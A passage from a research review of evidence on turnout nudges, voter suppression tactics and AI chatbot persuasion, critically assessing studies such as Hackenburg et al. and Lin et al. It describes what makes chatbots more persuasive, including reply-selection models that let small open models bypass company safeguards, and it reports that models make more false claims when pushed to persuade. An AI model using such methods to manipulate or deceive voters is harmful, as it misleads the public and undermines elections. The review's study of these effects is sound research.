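In *RCTs to Scale* (2022), the economists Stefano DellaVigna and Elizabeth Linos measured how large this problem is for nudges. They compared trials in academic journals with all 126 trials, whatever the result, by two American nudge units, teams that test small changes to government letters, forms and reminders. The units' trials covered 23 million people. The average nudge raised the share of people who did what it encouraged by 8.7 percentage points in the journals and by 1.4 points in the nudge units' trials. DellaVigna and Linos attribute about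 70% of the gap to selective publication, made worse by small samples. Much of the rest comes from differences between the nudges.

A dispute the same year showed how much the estimated average effect of nudges depends on the correction for missing studies. Stephanie Mertens and colleagues pooled more than 200 studies and reported an average effect of 0.43 standard deviations, though they acknowledged some publication bias. Maximilian Maier and colleagues reanalyzed the same data with a stronger correction and estimated 0.04, with an interval that reached down to zero. They added that some kinds of nudge might still work even if the average effect is near zero. The nudge units' results show a small effect that is clearly above zero, and they are better evidence than either estimate because they don't depend on guessing how many studies went unpublished.

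Turnout research is partly protected from this problem because many of the experiments are very large and use official records. But Mann and Haenschen warn that null results often go unpublished and that campaigns keep their best tactics secret, so they can't say whether the missing studies would raise or lower the averages.

Turnout effects can also shrink for reasons unrelated to publication. In a presidential election, people in the control group hear from other campaigns too, so an experiment measures only the effect of one additional message. The people who still don't vote are also harder to mobilize, and messages become less effective with repetition. Vote Forward's *2025 Results* reports that letters raised turnout by 0.3 to 0.5 percentage points in a Pennsylvania court election, an effect the group considers typical now that so many organizations contact voters. The letters had no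 effect on people who had already received letters from the group in 2024.

If language models make personal messages almost free, every campaign can send more of them, and the effect of each will probably fall. A campaign that starts using the models early could do better for a while.

### Chatbots and turnout

The only clearly positive field result for a chatbot predates modern language models. *Can Conversing with a Computer Increase Turnout?* (Mann, 2020) tested Resistbot, an automated service that people used to send messages to Congress. In a 2019 election, the bot reminded randomly chosen users to vote and gave them polling locations and hours. This raised turnout by 1.8 percentage points. Resistbot's own experiments in 2018 found smaller but significant increases. The company gave Mann the data and paid a fee of less than $2,500, but had no right to review the article.

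The result is weak evidence that conversation raises turnout, because the message was mostly a reminder with practical information. Resistbot's users had also chosen to use a political service, so the best comparison is with texts from groups that people have signed up with. Those texts raise turnout by about 0.7 percentage points in even-year general elections and may well raise it more in lower-profile ones.

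Most studies of language models and voting have used the models to inform voters. For *BallotBot*, Ash, Galletta and Opocher (2025) recruited 1,463 Californians before the November 2024 election and assigned each to one of three ballot measures. Half could question a chatbot that drew its answers from the official voter guide, and the other half got the guide itself. The chatbot group did 18% better on detailed questions about the measure, but a week later, without either source, the two groups scored the same. The chatbot had no clear effect on whether people said they had voted, or on how they voted.

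That result doesn't rule out an effect of the usual size. With about 730 people in each group, turnout would have to differ by around 4 percentage points to be distinguishable from chance, and most of the effects in the table above are smaller than that. Ash and colleagues relied on self-reported voting and compared the chatbot with another source of information rather than with nothing.

Semra Sevi and colleagues ran three experiments with nearly 2,900 voters under 35 who belonged to no party, as Macdonald (2026) reports for the University of Toronto. A chatbot explained where the parties stood on the issues each person cared about. Participants' knowledge of those positions rose by about 13 percentage points, but Sevi says there was "little effect on party preference or voting intention." The researchers had designed the chatbot to be neutral, so they weren't testing how well one could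 push people to vote.

Stanford Impact Labs' *Leveraging AI to Inform American Voters* reports a more encouraging result from a 2024 experiment with 2,474 eligible voters in California and Texas. People who used an AI voter guide reported a stronger intention to vote than people who used their preferred source of election information. The published results don't show whether more of them voted.

As of December 2026, no published randomized trial appears to have measured how text conversations with a language model affect turnout in official voting records. This is a large gap, because such a trial would be fairly easy to run. Campaigns already text millions of people, and researchers could compare an ordinary text, a text from a volunteer who answers replies, and a text from a model that does the same. They would need well over 100,000 people in each group to detect a difference of half a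 percentage point.

Simulated voters can't yet substitute for real ones. *Simulating and Experimenting with Social Media Mobilization Using LLM Agents* describes an attempt to recreate the Facebook experiment with language models playing the users. The simulation reproduced the general pattern of friends' influence but tended to exaggerate the size of the effects.

### Turnout compared with persuasion

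Canvassing in an even-year general election raises turnout by about 3 percentage points among the people reached, so 100 conversations with supporters would add about 3 votes to the margin. Kalla and Broockman's average for persuasion implies a gain of 1.2 votes from the same number of conversations. Canvassing for turnout adds more votes than persuasion as long as more than roughly 70% of the people canvassed favor the campaign's side. With a 60–40 split, it would add only 0.6 votes.

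Turnout's advantage over persuasion mostly disappears for cheap, impersonal messages. Ordinary mail raises turnout by 0.28 percentage points in these elections, and Kalla and Broockman's estimate for persuasion by mail, ads and similar contact is also 0.28. Only the turnout estimate is statistically distinguishable from zero, which makes that effect better established but doesn't show that it is larger. The claim that actions are easier to change than vote choices therefore rests mainly on evidence from personal contact and social pressure.

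Chatbots have produced much larger persuasion effects, but only in surveys. One open conversation produced a 21-point shift in a study by Velez and colleagues, which is larger than any turnout effect in large field experiments. They estimated a 1-point effect for eight weeks of covert argument, with an interval from −1.6 to 3.7, so the true effect could be zero or as large as the effect of canvassing on turnout.

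Effects on turnout also vary between people, because a message can't mobilize someone who was certain to vote anyway. *Get out the vote interventions increase inequality in voter turnout* (Enos and Fowler, 2014) found that campaigns had more effect on people who already voted often. *Do get-out-the-vote interventions really increase turnout inequality?* (Tomas-Valiente, Cinar and colleagues, 2025) reanalyzed individual data from 122 experiments without assuming that the effect rises or falls steadily with how often people vote, and found the largest effects among people who vote sometimes. Regular voters are easier to reach but respond least to contact, while people who rarely vote are harder to reach.

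The pattern appeared only in the United States, partly because contact there depends more on how often people vote. American voter files also make occasional voters easy to find. Kling and Stratmann selected people who had voted in exactly two of the previous four primary and general elections.

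## Keeping people from voting

There is much less evidence on efforts to keep people from voting than on efforts to get them to vote. Researchers can mail reminders to a million voters, but sending people to the wrong polling place would be unethical and, in some US states, a crime. The existing evidence comes from analyses of real past attempts, a mock election, and ordinary messages that happened to lower turnout.

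Young Mie Kim, a journalism professor who studies covert political advertising, says in the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Digital vote suppression efforts are targeting marginalized groups, report warns* that persuading people is really hard, but "it's easy to suppress turnout if you target people who are marginalized." Randomized experiments give this view little support so far, although none has tried the nastiest tactics in a real election.

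### Canada's robocalls

Before Canada's federal election of May 2011, some voters reportedly got a recorded call, supposedly from Elections Canada, the agency that runs federal elections, falsely saying that their polling place had moved. Canadians can vote only at the polling place for their own address, so anyone who believed the message could waste a trip or give up. Other voters reported harassing calls, some overnight, from people pretending to represent the Liberal candidate. The callers had allegedly phoned first to ask whether people would support the Conservatives, then called back those who said no.

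While the official investigation was still open, Cornwall and Kessler (2012) tried to estimate how many votes the calls had prevented, in *Does Misinformation Demobilize the Electorate?* They started from a list of 27 electoral districts, out of 308, where voters had complained.

Turnout was 53.3% in the districts on the list and 52.1% elsewhere, and a gap of about 1 percentage point remained after adjusting for results in the previous election. The gap probably arose because whoever placed the calls picked close races, where more people vote anyway, and not because the calls raised turnout. The average winning margin was 16.3 points in the listed districts and 22.8 in the others.

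Cornwall and Kessler got around this by comparing polling stations within the same district. Some neighborhoods lean Conservative and others lean toward the opposition. If the calls went to opposition voters and worked, turnout should have dropped more in opposition neighborhoods, and that gap should be wider in the districts with complaints. Their regression has this form:

turnout in 2011 = district baseline + *a* × turnout in 2008 + *b* × opposition share in 2008 + *c* × opposition share in 2008 (listed districts only)

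The baseline accounts for anything that affected a whole district, such as a close race. The number *b* is how much turnout fell in opposition neighborhoods across the country, and *c* is the extra fall in the listed districts. Across 59,373 polling stations, *c* was −0.051, with a standard error of 0.015. This means the turnout gap between an all-opposition station and an all-Conservative one was 5.1 points wider in the listed districts than elsewhere. The opposition had won about 60% of the vote in these districts, so the extra fall in turnout was about 3 points (60% of 5.1), or 2,500 voters per district. Six of the 27 districts were won by less than that, though Cornwall and Kessler stress that an average can't show what happened in any one district.

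The regression doesn't fully support the step from 5.1 to 3 points, because it measures only the gap between opposition and Conservative neighborhoods. The gap would widen if the calls kept opposition voters home, but also if the Conservatives had turned out more of their own supporters in those districts. Adjusting for Conservative campaign spending didn't change the result, but Cornwall and Kessler acknowledge in VoxEU's *Misinformation and elections* that unobserved differences in campaigning might explain it.

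They also had no record of who got a call. The list of districts came from the press and had apparently leaked from Elections Canada. In a 2012 poll, 4% of Canadians strongly agreed that they had received a call meant to confuse them about where to vote, yet only 800 people had formally complained about a call they received themselves. The effect of each call depends on how many went out, which is unknown. If every opposition voter in the listed districts got a call, the calls kept about one in twenty of them home. If only one in five got a call, the calls kept home one in four of those called. Ordinary prerecorded calls raise turnout by about 0.16 percentage points, so even the lower figure would make a call giving a false polling place about thirty times as powerful as a reminder to vote. That is possible, since a lie about the location can stop someone who fully intends to vote, but so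 large an effect needs stronger evidence than this.

By March 2012 the list had grown to 77 districts, and when Cornwall and Kessler used the longer list, their estimate shrank to −0.007, which is indistinguishable from zero. They had expected a smaller estimate, because news coverage probably prompted many of the later complaints. If none of the added districts had really received calls, including them would dilute the estimate to roughly −0.018, and −0.007 is within the margin of error of that figure.

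The other check is more damaging. Cornwall and Kessler ran the same regression on the change in turnout from 2006 to 2008, before the alleged calls, and got −0.061. That estimate is larger than the one for 2011, though it is less precise and not statistically significant. Opposition neighborhoods in these districts may already have been losing voters for some other reason. Cornwall and Kessler reply that stations where turnout fell in one election usually recovered in the next, so an earlier decline should not have carried over into 2011. This is a reasonable answer, but the method deserves only limited trust because it also finds an apparent effect in an election without robocalls.

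### Suppression ads in 2016

In the 2016 US presidential election, Russia's Internet Research Agency, which ran covert social media campaigns, bought Facebook ads urging people to boycott the vote and ran them in the name of a Black American group. Separately, a Florida man posing as the Clinton campaign told people to "vote from home," and a federal court later convicted him of conspiring to deprive people of their right to vote.

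Kim, Dahlke and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted digital voter suppression efforts likely decrease voter turnout*, examined who saw such ads and whether those people voted. About 13,500 people installed software that logged the ads on their screens in the six weeks before the election. The researchers then matched participants to official voting records, which is more reliable than asking people whether they voted.

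The researchers counted four kinds of ads as suppression: calls to boycott the election, deception about voting, promotion of third-party candidates, and attacks on a candidate on the voter's own side. This is a broad definition, since someone who switches to a third party still votes. Some of these ads targeted beliefs, so the study doesn't cleanly measure the effect of telling people to stay home.

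People who saw suppression ads differed from people who didn't, so the researchers used entropy balancing. This meant giving some members of the comparison group more weight than others until the two groups matched on 35 characteristics, including race, income, party and past voting. After balancing, turnout was 67.75% among people who had seen no suppression ads and 65.89% among people who had.

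The difference is 1.86 percentage points. In their media brief, Kim and colleagues call it a 1.9% drop "equivalent to 4.7 million fewer votes." That figure would be right only if every adult in the country had seen the ads, because 4.7 million is 1.86% of about 250 million, roughly the entire adult population. The article converts Clinton's popular-vote lead in the same way and gets 4.9 million votes, but the actual lead was about 2.9 million.

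The 14.2-percentage-point figure for the most heavily targeted group compares nonwhite people who saw the ads in mostly nonwhite counties of battleground states with white people who didn't see them in mostly white counties elsewhere. White turnout was about 12 points higher than nonwhite turnout nationally that year, so a gap between these groups would be likely even if the ads had done nothing, and the figure is not an estimate of the ads' effect. The estimate that compares people within the targeted group is larger, at 17.3 points. Kim and colleagues warn that some of their subgroup estimates are imprecise, and an effect this size would exceed the national turnout gap.

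Kim and colleagues argue that people don't choose which ads they see and so can't have selected themselves into the exposed group, but the advertisers did choose whom to target. The Russian ads went to people whom Facebook had tagged with interests such as "Martin Luther King, Jr." and "Malcolm X," and anyone trying to lower turnout has good reason to look for people whose commitment to voting is already weak. Balancing the groups removes only the differences the researchers measured. Because the main effect is under 2 points, a small unmeasured difference could account for all of it.

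The result also depends on the comparison group. Turnout among people who saw suppression ads did not differ significantly from turnout among people who saw only other political ads, or among people who saw no political ads. The difference is significant only when those two groups are combined. This could reflect smaller samples, but it makes the finding less secure. Turnout was also partly estimated. Someone missing from the voting records may have stayed home or may not have been matched to a record, and a statistical model filled in those cases.

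The study passed some tests. The ads did not appear to affect turnout in 2012, before anyone had seen them, and the researchers calculated that a hidden difference would have to be implausibly large to explain the result. They write that "causal inference nevertheless requires caution," but Kim told The Badger Herald, a student newspaper, that the study was "a smoking gun that closes and ends the discussion."

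### An election that wasn't cancelled

The only randomized test of outright deception, reported in Barton's *Keeping Out the Vote*, used a mock election. Barton first asked to run the experiment in a student government election, but university administrators refused to let anyone tamper with it. Barton then held the mock election online, alongside Virginia's 2009 race for governor. The 380 students who registered had a chance to win $1,000 if they voted.

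Early on election day, some of the students received an email from a stranger with the subject line "Election Cancelled." Turnout was 6.3% in that group and 11.6% among students who got no such message. Each group had 95 students, so 6 people voted instead of 11, though the result is often summarized as misinformation cutting turnout in half. The one-sided p-value was 0.10. In groups this small, the email would have had to lower turnout by about 8 points, most of the 11.6%, for the difference to be significant by the usual standard.

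Barton also warned another group to watch out for voter suppression, then sent them the same false email about a week later. Their turnout was 11.6%, the same as the control group's. The numbers are again tiny, but a warning could plausibly work better against a false date or location than against a political argument, because people can easily look up the correct one. Cornwall and Kessler expected the robocall scandal itself to act as a warning. They judged the calls extremely cost-effective but doubted that the tactic would work as well again on Canadians who had followed the news.

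### A reminder that backfired

Messages meant to raise turnout can lower it. On the morning before the 2016 election, political scientists emailed registered voters in Florida with the subject line "Please Remember to Vote Tomorrow." The email came from a real professor, contained no false information and appealed to social norms about voting. Among 328,181 people who had not voted early in person, it lowered turnout by 0.53 percentage points, from a base of 78.7%.

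The drop was much larger among Black voters, at 2.2 points (standard error 0.6). Turnout fell by about 1 point among Latino voters and by a statistically insignificant 0.3 points among white voters. The researchers estimated that their messages may have kept as many as 1,389 people from voting.

The researchers don't know why the message lowered turnout. About 700 people wrote back, many of them sounding worried, and the researchers suspect that an unexpected message from a stranger made a tense election more stressful. They also suggest that some Black voters may distrust academic researchers because of how such researchers have treated Black communities. Nickerson's thirteen earlier email experiments found negligible effects, so this result may be partly a fluke. Still, it is the strongest randomized evidence that a single cheap, truthful message can lower turnout in a real election.

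It also shows why measuring intentions isn't enough. A reviewer reading the email would have judged it harmless or even helpful, and the damage was visible only in the voting records.

### Eight months of attack ads

Aggarwal, Allen and colleagues, in *A 2 million-person, campaign-wide field experiment*, tested a much larger effort. In 2020, Acronym, a left-leaning nonprofit, spent $8.9 million over eight months on online ads against Donald Trump and for Joe Biden in five battleground states. It withheld the ads from a random group of voters. The about 60% of targets it could match to online accounts saw an average of 754 ads each.

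Average turnout barely moved, with an estimated change of −0.06 points and an interval from −0.30 to 0.17. Turnout rose by 0.4 points among people whom a statistical model had scored as leaning toward Biden and fell by 0.3 points among those scored as leaning toward Trump. The 0.7-point difference was statistically significant, but the drop among Trump leaners was not significant by itself.

Acronym meant its ads to change people's beliefs, and the ads may have changed behavior. Aggarwal and colleagues didn't measure opinions or vote choice, so they couldn't tell whether some Trump leaners came to think less of Trump or simply lost enthusiasm.

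Acronym spent $4.46 for each person matched, so if the 0.3-point drop is real, it spent roughly $900 for every Trump leaner its ads kept home. Trump leaners in this study were far from certain to vote for Trump. If a score of 65 means a 65% chance of supporting him, each lost voter moves the margin by an average of only 0.3 votes, so each net vote cost about $3,000. This somewhat overstates the cost because the same ads may also have won votes in other ways. Based on their results, Aggarwal and colleagues call it implausible that Russia's $150,000 of Facebook ads changed turnout enough to affect the 2016 election.

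Their result is hard to reconcile with the findings of Kim and colleagues, who logged 59,771 suppression ads. If each logged ad counts as one viewing, participants saw about six each on average. For both studies to be right, those few ads would have had to lower turnout several times as much as hundreds of Acronym's ads did. An ad telling Black voters that no candidate represents them might be more discouraging than a news story critical of Trump, but probably not by that much.

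### More trust, fewer votes

Beliefs and behavior can also move in opposite directions. Cao and Athey, in *Voter Confidence and Electoral Participation*, recruited about 14,000 registered voters by email for an online survey in the two weeks before the 2022 midterms. Half read that both parties oversee American elections, so neither can change the outcome alone. To make sure they paid attention, the researchers quizzed them on the subject and offered a chance to win a $20 gift card. The control group read only general information about the midterms.

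The share of people who fully trusted the election results rose by about 5 points. Turnout in official records fell by 1.4 points, from 60%. Nearly all the drop was among Republicans, and it was largest among those who saw the Democrats as less of a threat. Among them, 59.5% of those who read the message voted, compared with 66.1% of the control group. Cao and Athey suggest that the message made moderate Republicans less afraid of the other party and more confident that their own would win, which made voting feel less necessary.

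About 12% of the people assigned to read the message quit the survey, compared with less than 1% of the control group. This mainly affects the trust result, which held up even under worst-case assumptions about the people who quit. The turnout comparison seems safer because it includes almost equal numbers from each group. But the 6.6-point drop in turnout comes from only about 1,500 people and should be replicated before anyone relies on it.

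If only beliefs had been measured, this message would have looked like a success for democracy. But someone who wanted moderate Republicans to stay home could have used it effectively, and fact-checkers would have had no grounds to object.

A later trial in Houston shows how much depended on getting people's attention. Scimex's *For sceptical US conservatives, public information campaigns did not increase trust* describes the experiment, which Thad Kousser and colleagues analyzed, on roughly 148,000 conservative voters whom a model had identified as likely to doubt the integrity of elections. In the last weeks before the 2024 election, half of them were assigned to get videos, texts, television spots, online ads and postcards about the laws that protect Texas elections. The messages didn't increase turnout or general confidence in elections, though they may have slightly increased trust in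 voting by mail.

Similar messages raise trust much more in surveys. *Can official messaging on trust in elections break through partisan polarization* reports experiments with nearly 8,500 Americans in which one 30-second official message closed about a fifth of the gap in trust between Democrats and Republicans. The Houston trial doesn't contradict Cao and Athey's finding on turnout, because the campaign barely changed trust and so couldn't show how higher trust affects voting. The trial does suggest that their message would have had little effect on trust or turnout if sent as a postcard.

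### Is it easier than persuasion?

The table puts the estimated changes in turnout in order of size.

| Message | Change in turnout (pp) | Basis for the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Suppression ads, most targeted group, 2016 | −17.3 | balanced comparison, not randomized |
| "Election Cancelled" email, mock election | −5.3 | randomized, 95 people per group |
| Robocalls, Canada | −3.0 | polling stations compared, not randomized |
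| Reminder email, Black voters in Florida | −2.2 | randomized, 36,518 people |
| Suppression ads, everyone who saw them | −1.9 | balanced comparison, not randomized |
| Message about bipartisan oversight | −1.4 | randomized, about 14,000 people |
| Reminder email, all recipients | −0.5 | randomized, 328,181 people |
| Ads against Trump, Trump leaners | −0.3 | randomized, 512,660 people |

The three largest estimates come from studies that either weren't randomized or were tiny. Selection probably explains some of the size of these estimates. People who want to suppress votes target voters who might not turn out anyway, so turnout among those voters would be low even if the messages did nothing. Chance probably explains some of it too, especially in Barton's small groups.

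But the studies differ in the tactics they examine as well as in their designs. Researchers can randomize reminders and ordinary ads in a real election but not lies about where to vote, so they can study the harshest tactics only with weak designs. The existing evidence can't show whether lies about polling places really keep far more people home than attack ads do, or whether bias in the weaker studies only makes it look that way.

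With ordinary online ads, keeping people from voting looks no easier than changing their vote. Acronym's ads reduced turnout among Trump leaners by an estimated 0.3 percentage points, about the same as Kalla and Broockman's average of 0.28 for persuasion by mail, ads and similar contact. Neither estimate is statistically distinguishable from zero. Persuasion does more to the vote margin, because each converted voter shifts it by 2 votes, while each Trump leaner who stays home shifts it by about 0.3.

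The comparison changes when a message discourages a group that votes almost entirely one way. In a group that splits 90–10, the 2.2-point drop in turnout from the Florida email would move the margin by about 1.7 votes per 100 people emailed. Persuasion at 0.28 points would move it by less than 0.6. That is the best case for Kim's view, but it depends on a single experiment that was meant to raise turnout. The researchers can't explain why turnout fell instead, so someone trying to repeat the effect wouldn't know what to write.

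None of these efforts needed a language model. The Canadian callers allegedly used recordings in 2011. The robocall in New Hampshire's 2024 primary used a cloned voice, but directing people to a false polling place doesn't require one. AI could help more with the earlier call that asked people whom they supported, because a campaign gains little from keeping voters home if it doesn't know whose voters they are.

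## Chatbots that argue about politics

Campaign contact in American general elections has close to zero effect on vote choice on average. In survey experiments, about ten minutes with a chatbot typically moves people's opinions on a policy by around 10 points on a 100-point scale. Much of that gap comes from the difference between surveys and field trials, so comparing chatbots with people who argue under the same conditions is a better way to estimate AI uplift.

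### What makes a chatbot persuasive

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, published in *Science* in 2025 by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, reports the largest experiments. The researchers recruited 76,977 UK adults and used 19 language models, each instructed to argue for a set position on one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with the position from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, and the researchers compared them with a control group that had no persuasive conversation. Participants could leave after two exchanges and still be paid, but on average they stayed for seven, which took nine minutes.

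Talking with GPT-4o moved opinion by about 9 percentage points, while reading a 200-word message it had written moved opinion by 6.1. In *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) had found no clear advantage for interactive messages over a generic one, but their studies were smaller.

The researchers then tried several ways of making the models more persuasive.

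| Change | Gain (pp) |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o from March 2025 instead of August 2024 | 3.5 |
| Choosing the most persuasive of 12 or more draft replies, open models | 2.3 |
| The same method, commercial models | 0.6 |
| A prompt to use facts and evidence, instead of just "be as persuasive as you can" | 2.3 |
| Ten times the computing power in initial training | 1.6 |
| Personalization | 0.4 |

The two versions of GPT-4o are probably the same size, so the gap between them probably comes from post-training, the later stage of training that shapes how a model responds to people. The researchers also trained a second model on about 56,000 conversations to predict which of several draft replies would change the listener's mind most, and used it to choose which reply to send. Choosing replies this way made a small open model that can run on a laptop about as persuasive as the older GPT-4o. Someone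 could therefore build a persuasive chatbot without using a leading company's model or being bound by its safeguards.

Personalization did little to increase persuasion, even when the researchers trained models on participants' opinions, demographics and party. Prompts to appeal to the listener's moral values, or to use the sympathetic listening of "deep canvassing," worked less well than a plain instruction to be persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that the best combination of model, prompt and training would move opinion by 15.9 points on average, and by 26.1 points among people who initially disagreed.

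### Candidates and a ballot measure

People should be easier to persuade about policies on which they have no firm view than about presidential candidates. Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) tested both in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*. Before the 2024 US election, they randomly assigned 2,306 Americans to talk with a chatbot that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. Participants knew the chatbot would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, *Artificial intelligence*, 2025). After about six minutes, the pro-Harris chatbot had moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points toward Harris, according to Bailey and Torres (2025) in *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion*.

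A shift of a few points on a preference scale may not change any votes. One of Nature's referees, in the peer review file *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues* (2025), worried about people who only moved from 100 to 98. Lin and colleagues also asked people how they would vote if the election were that day. Those who had talked with the pro-Harris chatbot were 3.1 points more likely to choose Harris than those who had talked with the pro-Trump one. Because that figure compares two chatbots pushing in opposite directions, each chatbot probably moved the Harris vote by about half as much, or 1.5 points.

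The same comparison between opposed chatbots gave much larger differences elsewhere.

| Contest | People compared | Gap between opposed chatbots (points out of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| US president, 2024 | 2,306 | 2.9 |
| Polish president, 2025 | 523 | 9.9 |
| Canadian federal election, 2025 | 766 | 10.0 |
| Massachusetts ballot measure on psychedelics, people without strong views | 193 | 22.7 |

In Canada and Poland, each chatbot moved its listeners by about 5 points from where they had started. The Star's *Studies* (2025) reports shifts of up to 10 points among opposition supporters, which fits an average of 5 if a candidate's existing supporters hardly moved. David Rand, a senior author, told the AFP news agency that roughly one in ten respondents in those countries switched their vote, compared with one in 25 in the United States.

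The order of the contests fits Broockman and Kalla's finding that messages have less effect when voters already know a lot about a candidate. This is only suggestive, because the experiments also differed in their models and prompts. Among people without strong views, the conversations about psychedelics had no detectable effect on support for legalizing cannabis, so they seem to have changed opinions of one proposal more than general attitudes to drugs.

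Each American chatbot also raised the stated likelihood of voting among its own candidate's supporters by more than 2 points out of 100, but neither lowered it among the opponent's supporters. Arguing for Harris won over some Trump supporters without discouraging the rest from voting. In Canada, the chatbots had no significant overall effect on supporters' stated likelihood of voting. All of these results measure what people said they intended to do, and people often don't act on their intentions.

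Lin and colleagues also told a random subset of the chatbots in Canada and Poland to avoid facts and evidence. This reduced the gap between chatbots backing opposing candidates from 10.0 to 4.2 points in Canada and from 9.9 to 2.2 in Poland. When told to avoid facts, the chatbot for the Polish candidate Karol Nawrocki moved his own supporters 3.3 points toward his opponent.

### AI against debaters and canvassers

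None of these results shows how much AI adds, because a skilled person with the same ten minutes might have done as well. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg and colleagues tested this by matching each participant live with an AI model or a human persuader, without saying which, for a text conversation about one of ten UK policies. The median conversation lasted 14 minutes. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

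| Human persuaders | Number | Effect on opinion (pp) | AI's lead (pp) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random online workers | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The researchers recruited skilled persuaders to compete against the AI. The tournament began with 1,154 people and ran for four rounds, and about the top tenth went on to face the AI. The debaters had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the policies everyone would argue about, had about eight hours of paid research time, and were paid more per conversation the closer their results came to the AI's. The canvassers came from a UK fundraising firm and had held a median of about 10,000 conversations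 in their careers. They received the issues a week in advance and earned £140 an hour. The most successful persuaders among the tournament winners, debaters and canvassers could also win up to £1,000.

The AI was more persuasive than every group of human persuaders on all ten policies. Among people who initially opposed the position, 48% supported it after talking with an AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking with a person. In the first two studies, the best individual human persuader had an estimated effect 4 points below the AI average.

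For the second study, 43 debaters came back to practice against the AI that had beaten them. They could read its instructions and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. They then wrote longer messages with more facts, but their persuasiveness rose by only 1.0 point (95% confidence interval −0.5 to 2.5), which could be chance.

The AI lost its lead when its replies were made shorter and slower. Normally it replied almost at once with about 294 words, whereas the debaters took 95 seconds to write 54. The researchers made some of the AI models write about 55 words and wait 92 seconds before sending them. These models did no better than the coached debaters (estimated difference 0.0 points, −1.7 to 1.6). Because the restriction changed both length and speed, the experiment can't show which matters more.

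The ban on pasting text probably helped the AI too. It kept participants from using AI-written arguments, but it also made the human persuaders type every message from scratch. A campaign volunteer with a file of prepared answers could send facts much faster.

### More claims, true or false

Hackenburg and colleagues think the AI was more persuasive because it could fit more information into a conversation. The AI made about 37 checkable factual claims per conversation at full speed and about 12 when restricted. Across the 13 groups of human and AI persuaders in the first two studies, the average number of claims, on a logarithmic scale, accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect. On that scale, an increase from 5 claims to 10 corresponds to the same gain as an increase from 20 to 40. After adjusting for the number of claims, the researchers could no longer detect a difference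 in persuasiveness between AI and humans.

An R² of 0.89 is weaker evidence than it sounds, because it describes 13 averages rather than thousands of individual conversations. The researchers also didn't randomly assign the number of claims, and groups that made more claims differed in other ways. In the Science study, where the researchers randomized prompts and training methods, the number of claims explained 44% of the variation in persuasive effect.

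One comparison does not fit this account well. Coaching raised the debaters' claims by about 1.6 per conversation, or 54%, which implies a total of between four and five. The restricted AI made about 12 but was no more persuasive than the coached debaters. Either the debaters chose better claims or something besides the number of claims helped them. Still, the experiments in Canada and Poland are good evidence that facts matter, because the researchers randomly assigned whether the AI could use them.

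Hackenburg and colleagues found that accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion. People also couldn't tell when a persuader was unreliable. The share of false claims in a conversation had almost no correlation (0.05) with whether people felt their partner had lied or made things up.

The models' accuracy fell as they made more factual claims. In the Science study, 81% of claims were accurate overall, but for the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, 62% were accurate when the prompt asked for facts, compared with 78% with other prompts. In Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Are Shockingly Good at Political Persuasion*, Rand says this happens because a model eventually runs out of good evidence and "has to start grasping at straws."

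False claims may be a by-product of making many claims rather than something that helps persuade people. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to make things up, it did not become more persuasive. This was a weak test, however, because the model's share of inaccurate claims rose by only 2.5 percentage points. If listeners don't penalize false claims, someone with a bad case can still have a chatbot argue it at length.

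### What remains after ten months

After one month, people in the Science study kept between 36% and 42% of the change in opinion that GPT-4o had produced. Rand told AFP the figure was around half, and put it at a third for the American election experiment.

Opinions had moved most of the way back by the time Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed people from the debater and canvasser studies again in September 2026, 5 to 10 months (median 10) after their conversations. Among the 2,782 people who answered, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (0.4 to 3.3). The human persuaders' effect had gone from 7.3 to 0.4 (−1.1 to 1.9), which is indistinguishable from zero. The AI's lead was down to 1.5 points. The researchers hadn't preregistered this follow-up, but people who had talked with an AI were no more or less likely to return than people who had talked with a human.

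The effect on people's opinions does not seem to fade at a constant rate. If it shrank by 60% every month, almost nothing would remain after five months, let alone ten. A small part may last much longer than the rest, although the one-month and ten-month figures were measured with different models and on different issues. A conversation in the final week before an election should influence voters several times as much as one held the previous winter.

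The follow-up also helps with a common worry about survey experiments, that participants say what they think the researchers want to hear. Hackenburg and colleagues argue that such politeness wouldn't last for months. That is a good reason to think the 1.9 points that remained were real persuasion, but it does little to show whether the 11 points that disappeared were too.

### Why campaigns get smaller effects

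Human canvassers in these experiments moved opinion by 6.9 points, and random online workers with no training moved it by 4.7. In Kalla and Broockman's field experiments, personal contact near a general election moved votes by an average of 0.58 points. People without AI thus had effects about ten times as large when they typed to a paid participant about a policy. Most of the difference between the chatbot studies and the campaign studies must therefore come from the setting, the subject and the way researchers measure the outcome.

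A chatbot's influence depends partly on whether people are paying attention to the subject. Velez and colleagues also instructed their covertly persuasive chatbot to make social media sound better than it otherwise would, but this time they paid participants to discuss social media with it. Opinion moved by 0.168 standard deviations, five times the effect of the covert arguments about universal basic income, and 0.101 remained three weeks later. The topics differed, but getting people to talk about the subject clearly helped.

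The participants may also be unusually persuadable. Velez and colleagues recruited registered voters by email for their main experiment, where one open conversation about basic income moved opinion by 0.36 standard deviations. In a similar test they ran on Prolific, a paid survey website, the effect was 0.56 with one model and 0.82 with another. The participants in the contests against debaters and canvassers also came from Prolific. Hackenburg and colleagues, who used online workers too, argue that such samples are still good for comparing methods, even if the absolute effects don't carry over to other people.

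Prior knowledge, which limits the effect of campaign messages about famous candidates, mattered here too. In the contests with human experts, the AI led by 7.0 points among people who knew relatively little about the issue and by 5.4 points among those who knew more.

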